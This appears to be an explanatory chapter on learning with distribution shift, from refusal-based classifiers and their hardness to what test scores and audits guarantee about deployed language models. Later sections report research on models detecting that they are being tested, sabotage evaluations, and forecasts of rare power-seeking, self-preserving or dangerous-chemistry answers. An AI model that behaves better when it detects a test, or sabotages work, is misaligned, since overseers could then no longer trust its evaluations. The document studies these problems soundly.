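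Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by putting a price on refusals. Each error on Q costs 1, each refusal on Q costs a fixed smaller amount α, and refusals on P don't count. Their learner considers every classifier that fits the training data as a possible true rule and chooses its refusals to minimize the highest cost that any of them could produce. Every quantity in this calculation is known, so the learner doesn't have to estimate how P and Q differ. Its average cost per test case is at most

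α · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

on average over samples. With α = 0.1, d = 2, n = 10,000 and a distance of 0.3, the bound is about 0.036, of which 0.030 pays for refusals. If Q = P, it is 0.006. The improvement applies only to the average, because a bound that holds with high probability must still allow a cost of about α/√n. If an office knows roughly what a refusal costs, for instance in staff time, this model fits its problem better than separate limits on errors and refusals.

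### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler method on images of eight handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 lower-case images and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half the images in each set were new lower-case letters. The rest of the first set were capitals. For the rest of the second set, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel very slightly in each copy.

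The method was a one-round version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that ignores the training labels. The full URejectron looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training cases and disagree on many test cases. The one-round version only trains a separate classifier to tell training images from test images, and declines to label the images that look most like test images. With a suitable cut-off, it refused few images from P and made few errors on the images it labelled, on both test sets. Before refusals, the two letter classifiers had error rates of 3.6 and 1.3 percent on ordinary lower-case letters.

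They also ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to decline from the training data alone:

| Test images | Declined | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half copies of misclassified images | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well, but it had no way to detect that a few images were repeated. The reported error rate of 76.78 percent probably covers only the copied images, because it is too high for the whole mixed set. SelectiveNet answered on about 79 percent of ordinary letters and was almost always right, so its error rate across all its answers could not have exceeded about 48 percent.

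The experiment supports the argument for looking at test cases, but it is an easy test of the method because capitals and thousands of near-identical copies are simple to distinguish from ordinary lower-case letters. The theorems also don't cover the one-round shortcut. A classifier from H may be unable to separate a cluster of dangerous test cases from the training data, so Rejectron compares candidate rules instead.

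### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, allows only one refusal, which covers everything. The learner again sees labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It either rejects Q altogether or accepts it and returns a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must meet two conditions:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε.
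- Completeness: if Q = P, it accepts.

A learner could trivially satisfy soundness alone by rejecting every Q. A TDS learner may reject all of the merged firm's mail because of the French spam, while a PQ learner would still handle the rest. But if the TDS learner accepts, the office gets a classifier that answers every message, with a guarantee under Q that required no labels from Q.

It is easy to build a TDS learner from a PQ learner. The office runs the PQ learner and measures the share of new mail that the learner declines to classify. If the share is small, the office accepts Q and uses h on everything, since h can be wrong only on the declined messages and on at most a fraction ε of the others. If the share is large, it rejects Q. When Q = P, the share is small, so the office accepts Q, as completeness requires.

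In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that the reverse is possible when P is arbitrary, although it seems much harder because the learner has to turn a single verdict on all the mail into a decision about each message. Their method turns any fast TDS learner into a fast PQ learner, so the two problems are computationally equivalent.

The proof starts by running the TDS learner on P and Q. If it accepts, its classifier can answer every case. If it tends to reject, its verdict contains some information about how P and Q differ. For example, a learner might look at 1,000 test cases and accept 99 percent of the time if they come from P, but only 49 percent of the time if they come from Q. Replacing the P cases with Q cases one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. If the other 999 cases stay as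 they were at that step and a new case fills the remaining place, the learner is slightly more likely to accept when the new case comes from P than when it comes from Q. Its verdict is therefore weak evidence of where a single case came from.

Standard boosting, which would combine many such weak verdicts by retraining on changed distributions, fails here because the TDS learner may at some point accept one of those distributions. It then returns a classifier that is accurate on that distribution, which may be very different from Q, and provides no further evidence for telling P from Q.

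Klivans and colleagues instead use the weak evidence to sort inputs into smaller and smaller regions, and run the TDS learner separately on the part of P and Q in each region. If the learner accepts, they use its classifier there. If nearly all the cases in a region come from Q, they decline to answer, which causes few refusals on P. If nearly all come from P, they can give any answer, because the region contains few test cases. Otherwise they find new weak evidence and sort further. Altogether, the errors on Q and refusals on P stay within a constant multiple of ε, and the number of runs grows only polynomially. The proof needs a TDS learner that can handle arbitrary training distributions, because the learner has to work on P restricted to each region.

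### Why it is hard to compute

The equivalence means that TDS learning inherits the known hardness of PQ learning. For conjunctions, PQ learning is at least as hard as PAC learning a rule that joins any number of conjunctions with "or", and nobody has found a fast algorithm for that problem in decades of work. The elimination algorithm learns a conjunction very quickly when Q = P, but according to Klivans and colleagues' result, certifying its accuracy on an arbitrary Q, or else rejecting Q, is probably infeasible when there are many attributes.

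The same holds for halfspaces. TDS learning them with error ε is at least as hard as PAC learning regions enclosed by about 1/ε straight boundaries, and no one knows whether a fast algorithm exists even for two boundaries. The difficulty remains even if all cases must lie some distance from the boundary.

Rejectron doesn't contradict this, because it assumes a program that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on any dataset. Usually no classifier in H fits Rejectron's artificial dataset, and minimizing mistakes on such data is hard even for conjunctions. The office could try all 3.5 billion conjunctions of twenty attributes, but with a hundred attributes there are about 5 × 10^47, which is too many to try.

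These hardness results concern arbitrary training distributions and do not apply if P has a known, simple form. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ learners for halfspaces whose running time is not exponential in the number of measurements when P is a normal distribution. The learner searches for polynomials of the measurements that take much larger values on the test cases than P would produce. Almost all the cases with extreme values must then come from outside P, so the learner declines them and repeats the search.

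When some halfspace makes no errors, the running time is the number of measurements raised to a power proportional to ln(1/ε), and ln(1/ε) is about 4.6 for ε = 0.01. In the agnostic setting, the power grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 even for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the algorithm is efficient only in theory.

Completeness lets a TDS learner reject any Q that is not exactly P, and the two hardly ever match exactly. Earlier algorithms compared averages under the two distributions and could reject Q for a shift much smaller than ε. The paper by Goel and colleagues also gives tolerant learners, which must accept any Q whose total variation distance from P is below a constant multiple of ε.

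Klivans and colleagues proved that a learner can get around this hardness for halfspaces, and PQ-learn them quickly for any P and Q, if it may ask for the correct label of any input before the test cases arrive. The learner asks for the labels of random points, then estimates the direction of the boundary by averaging the points on one side with mirror images of those on the other. It answers only on cases far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining uncertainty couldn't change their label. If most training cases lie too close, it stretches the space to move a reasonable share of them away from the boundary, answers on those, and repeats the process on the rest.

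With high probability, every answer is then correct, so the learner doesn't need to see the test cases. Conjunctions are simpler still, since twenty queries were enough to find the office's exact rule. But someone must label whatever the learner queries, and random points in a space of measurements may not correspond to any message a person could read.

Asking for labels doesn't help in every related model. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, studied learners that face no shift but must check their assumptions about P. They showed that asking for labels can't make such a learner much faster than the best learner that uses only random examples and may take the assumptions for granted. They prove this by answering the learner's questions with coin tosses, which is possible because the setting is agnostic, so the labels need not follow any rule.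 In Klivans and colleagues' setting, a halfspace determines all the labels, so each answer narrows down the boundary.

### When cases arrive one at a time

A live mail server can't always wait to classify messages in a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which ordinary cases come from P and an attacker may insert any number of others. The learner answers or declines each case, then sees the correct label. It is penalised for wrong answers and for declining ordinary cases, but not for declining inserted ones. It is never told which cases were inserted.

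If the learner must always answer, an attacker can keep causing errors indefinitely, even when the rule is a simple cut-off, because he can always send another score between the highest known legitimate score and the lowest known spam score. If the learner can refuse to answer and knows P, its total error over T cases is at most about d² log T. For a learner that doesn't know P, Goel and colleagues give a method for classes of VC dimension 1 with a total error of about √(T log T). For a million cases and d = 1, these bounds are about 14 and 3,700, leaving out constants. Knowing the distribution of ordinary mail therefore greatly reduces the bound, and an office could estimate that distribution from an archive of unlabelled messages if it was sure that no attacker had contributed to them.

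### What refusals can't fix

All these methods, apart from some agnostic versions, assume that one rule f in H labels both the old and the new mail perfectly. Refusals protect against unfamiliar inputs, but not against familiar inputs whose labels have changed. For example, if the new partners want the trade newsletter, every classifier that fits the old labels still marks it as spam, so Rejectron finds no disagreement and keeps blocking it.

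A PQ guarantee also weakens if even the best classifier in H makes some errors. Suppose that classifier's error is at most η on both the old and the new mail. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can then guarantee that its error on Q and its refusal rate on P are both below √(η/8). This limit is about 3.5 percent when η is 1 percent, and it rises with η.

A learner may also decline most of Q and still meet its guarantee. If the office moves to a country whose mail looks nothing like its old mail, TV(P, Q) is close to 1 and the limit on refusals disappears. The office then has to have someone read the declined messages or pay for a better classifier. It can use the refusals to choose which messages to label next, but in some settings it cannot label them because privacy rules forbid anyone to read the new cases.

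The limit on refusals, like the limit on errors, is an average over P, so a filter that declines to classify 1 percent of the old mail could decline every message from overseas clients. When the inputs describe people, the program may refuse to classify the same group every time. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for programs that classify faces by gender, where the *Gender Shades* audit found that most errors were on darker-skinned women. A program that declined to classify those women would make fewer errors, but they would still get a worse service than everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data, even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning.

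## What can a test score say about a deployed AI system?

A company that releases a language model usually knows how often the model failed on a set of test cases. To see what this failure rate guarantees about the model in use, we first need to know which bounds work for a network with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Why counting classifiers fails

Under the finite-class bound in the agnostic setting, the true error can exceed the error on m training examples by roughly √(ln|H|/(2m)). A network with 4 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(64 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 44 billion. With 456,000 examples, the margin is about 22,000 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because every classifier satisfies it. Shrinking the margin to 10 points would take about 2.2 trillion examples.

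The VC dimension doesn't help, because it also grows with the number of parameters, as Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), standard bounds on the error rate of deep networks are often above 100 percent. These bounds have to cover every setting of the parameters, including those that merely memorize the training data.

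### Bounds for compressed models

The union bound doesn't have to treat all candidates alike. Suppose each classifier has a description in some fixed code, and one that takes C bits to describe gets a share 2^(−C) of the failure probability δ. With a suitable code, the shares add up to at most 1, and the margin for that classifier is

√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

A network that compresses well gets a narrow margin of error, however many parameters it has. This is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound.

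Zhu and colleagues applied a bound of this kind to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They took the pre-trained model as given, so they had to count only the bits that describe the change to it. They trained a "teacher" model in the usual way, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. For mathematics, the change takes 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 training problems, the formula gives a margin of about 8 points. Estimating the student's accuracy from a sample of problems and answers raises the total margin to about 11 points.

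They did the same for programming, general knowledge and database queries. In the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the pre-trained model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

The guarantee covers only the student, which kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to earlier bounds for language models, which hold for compressed or rounded versions of the models but may not hold for the originals. The proof also assumes that the pre-trained model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. Those problems come from public collections, and if pre-training included some of them, the model's accuracy on them could be misleadingly high.

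Other bounds cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Tokens in one document aren't independent, so an ordinary bound has to count documents rather than tokens. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A bound that counts documents therefore requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance. Finzi and colleagues instead bound the model's average loss if each passage of the training text stayed fixed and the next token were drawn afresh.

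In a typical case, Finzi and colleagues' bound is about 1.8 nats above a measured loss of 2 nats per token. A loss of 2 nats means the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 7. The bound guarantees about 1 in 45, which is far better than guessing among 50,000 tokens. But it covers only next tokens that follow passages from the training text. It doesn't limit how often a chatbot gives a false or dangerous answer to a new question. They acknowledge that the quality of generated text may matter more.

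A non-vacuous bound can also be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* reports a bound of 14.8 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small, using 200,000 calibration examples. The measured loss was 7.4 bits, and random guessing would give 15.6. With 32,000 examples, the bound was 20.1 bits, which is worse than random guessing and therefore vacuous.

Developers who change only the network's prompt choose from a far smaller hypothesis class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln|H| for all 20-token prompts is about 216. The margin is above 100 percentage points with 100 labelled examples and about 10 with 10,000. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds for prompts can be vacuous when examples are few, and tightens them by assigning more likely prompts a larger share of the failure probability in advance.

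### Why a held-out test still works

A held-out test avoids this problem because the model is fixed before the test cases are used. With 4,096 fresh problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.9 points at 95 percent confidence, compared with 11 points for the mathematics student. The test works equally well for the uncompressed teacher. Bounds from training data are still useful for explaining why large networks generalize, and when there are too few labelled examples to set some aside for a test.

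The test cases need not come from P, the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues prove that if labelled cases come from another distribution Q, and nobody used them to choose the model, the bound on accuracy under Q no longer depends on the description length. Without labelled cases from Q, their guarantee no longer applies when the distribution shifts from P to Q.

As with the office's spam filter, the test cases must be independent draws from the distribution of cases the model will receive in use, and they must not have influenced the model. Benchmark questions that have leaked into the training data violate the second condition.

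### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model passes n independent trials without a failure. As for the spam filter that made no mistakes on its held-out messages, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

The last column below applies this limit to a system with a billion uses a day:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
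|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, but a billion uses would produce about 100,000.

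If the system fails once in n test trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials to rule out a rate above one in a million.

A test that runs 3,000 prompts a thousand times each has 3 million trials but only 3,000 independent draws of the prompt. Even if every answer is fine, as many as 0.1 percent of users' prompts could cause a failure every time.

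Someone also has to recognize each failure. At a minute per answer, checking 3 million answers takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is faster, but one that misses half of all failures doubles the limit to 6/n. Graders also raise false alarms. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and had a language model flag suspicious cases. People reviewed some of the flagged cases and found only false alarms.

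### Cheap errors and catastrophic ones

A test puts an upper bound on how often a system fails, so the bound on average cost grows with the cost of the worst possible failure. For example, 10,000 trials without a failure bound the average cost at 0.03 cents per use if a failure costs at most a dollar, but at $300,000 per use if a failure could cost a billion dollars.

An average also makes more sense when people can undo the errors. A worker can rescue a newsletter from the spam folder, and after enough complaints the office can retrain the filter. With a catastrophe there may be no chance to learn from the first one, so the important quantity is the probability that it ever happens. If each of N uses fails independently with probability p, that probability is

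1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion uses stays below 5 percent only if the chance per use, p, is below about 5 in 100 billion. Showing this by testing would take about 58 billion trials without a catastrophe, or about 58 times the number of uses. A developer who claims that a catastrophe is this unlikely needs evidence other than a count of such trials.

### Do test cases resemble real use?

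All these calculations assume that test cases and real cases come from the same distribution. This is hard to arrange because, as Jones and colleagues point out, adversaries can adapt their queries to the model, and people may try new tasks as models become more capable. Data from a trial release make the test more like real use, but can't show how use will change later.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, add another difficulty because their actions determine what they see next. Suppose a developer tests a coding agent one step at a time on logs of human programmers' work, and the agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps. A task of twenty steps then has an 18 percent chance of containing a mistake. After the first mistake, the agent may be working with broken code of a kind that the logs never contained, so the 1 percent error rate may no longer apply.

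The developer can instead count each whole task as one trial. This works if the test environment responds to the agent the same way the real one does. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee extends to tasks with several steps but excludes live online tools and environments that change between training and deployment.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

The two distributions can also differ in a way that the model detects. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test score overstates how well it will behave in use.

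In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, they asked a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the interaction came from an evaluation. For each model, they chose up to five questions that worked well on a fifth of the transcripts, then scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC (0.5 for guessing) ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

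We can turn the highest score into a statement about the two distributions. Let D be the total variation distance between test transcripts and real ones. At any cut-off, the share of test transcripts above it can exceed the share of real ones by at most D. It follows that

AUC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

An AUC of 0.89 therefore requires D to be at least 0.53, ignoring sampling error. The simple shift bound adds D to the test error, so even with a perfect test score, it allows an error rate above 50 percent in real use.

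This distance partly reflects how Li and colleagues assembled the transcripts. Many of the tests were short question-and-answer sets, while the real transcripts were more often coding sessions. The real transcripts also came from several models. In a separate analysis, which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts looked. The experiment measures only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, so it doesn't show that any model behaved differently because it recognized one.

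Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to make tests harder to recognize. They copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and compared simulated sessions with real ones from their institute. On ordinary coding tasks, the most successful model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated session 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models could still distinguish the sabotage tests from real sessions. The researchers suspect that this may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do the most dangerous tasks in real use.

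Counting how often a model mentions being tested can give the wrong impression of how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the same institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent of cases. The paper also cites experiments in which altering models' internal signals of test awareness changed their safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied by model.

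More realistic tests may reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the rate at which GPT-5.2 identified simulated deployments as tests was much closer to its rate for real use than to its rate for traditional tests. Where a difference remains, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that test results can still be informative, but that developers should limit the claims they base on them. For example, a test that finds no sabotage would support a claim about how the model behaves in situations it takes for tests, but a claim about its unobserved work would need further evidence.

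### Checking answers in real use

One position in the safety debate is that validation cases must match those in deployment, but training cases need not. If the training cases match poorly, the score will probably be lower, but the bound from held-out cases will still be valid, and the developer will see the low score. A developer can guarantee that validation cases match deployment by checking a random sample of the deployed system's answers.

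For a system used a billion times a day, a developer might check 3 million of that day's answers, chosen at random. If all are correct, the day's failure rate was below one in a million at 95 percent confidence, however much users' requests had changed since training. A model's ability to recognize when it is being tested matters much less here, provided that the answers to check are chosen after the model has responded and nothing in its input indicates which ones will be checked.

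The result is still an average, and up to 1,000 failures could be among the answers that nobody checked. It also applies only to the period the sample came from. An audit on Monday doesn't bound Tuesday's error if the requests change overnight, and auditors may find a catastrophic action only after it has caused harm.

For many tasks, the auditor doesn't know the correct answer and has to judge the model's justification instead. The bound then limits the rate of unconvincing answers, which may be lower than the rate of wrong ones. The blog post *Thoughts on AI safety* argues that verifying a solution is generally easier than creating one, as when ordinary mathematicians check a great mathematician's proof. But it acknowledges that researchers don't yet have methods that reliably drive such models' error probability to zero by spending more effort on checking.

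### Forecasting failures that tests don't find

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures before release. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behavior, from the model's own token probabilities or by sampling many answers. An ordinary test records only whether a query produced a failure, and a single answer would almost never reveal a failure with a probability of one in a million.

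The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, should fall as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = e^(−20), about 2 in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has p = e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 should have p = e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 8 percent. The developer would have a warning even though the original test probably never produced a harmful answer.

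They tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst query, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

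They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it addresses the difference in scale but not a shift in distribution. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, so they didn't check extrapolation by a factor of a million, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones. The forecast may also miss a failure that depends on an unusual trigger, because the ten worst test queries might be unrelated to that trigger.

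### Expecting the shift

Plaut argues that a deployed agent will eventually face situations unlike its training, and that training data can't always settle what it should do in them. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter. If there is a vase on the counter in a new kitchen, the training data don't determine whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training data would fix this case but not other unfamiliar ones. He therefore wants agents to detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

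Plaut and his colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 percent of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability, and under the other, it asked at random moments during play. Several more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

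Plaut says all the methods were moderately successful at best. Asking the mentor for help at random moments worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so the mentor could still fetch the coin later. He also accepts that an agent with bad goals might misreport its uncertainty. He intends the method as part of training an agent to be cooperative, not as a way to detect an uncooperative one.

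### Does broad training make most inputs familiar?

A more optimistic view is that models trained on enough varied data will seldom encounter anything truly new. If the training data includes most kinds of things that people write, most of their requests will resemble something in it. *Thoughts on AI safety* describes a pre-trained language model as "an imitation of all of humanity", which shows why this view is attractive, though it doesn't make the argument itself.

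The best evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested each of their four students on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the student's guaranteed accuracy was higher than the pre-trained model's. The mathematics student improved on all three other subjects, by as much as 25.9 points on general knowledge. Fine-tuning on one subject can therefore improve accuracy on another. However, the student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4 points below the pre-trained model's. All four subjects were probably common in the pre-training data, so the results are weaker evidence about situations that are entirely new to the model.

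Plaut cites a study by Kärkkäinen and Joo in which a network trained on a racially balanced set of face photographs was more accurate overall, and more consistent across racial groups, than an identical network trained mostly on white faces. He thinks broader training is probably beneficial, but that covering every situation is impossible for a sufficiently general system.

The optimistic view is most convincing for ordinary requests and errors that people can correct. If a system receives a billion requests a day and 99.9999 percent are familiar, it still receives 1,000 unfamiliar ones each day. An attacker can also send unfamiliar requests as often as they like.
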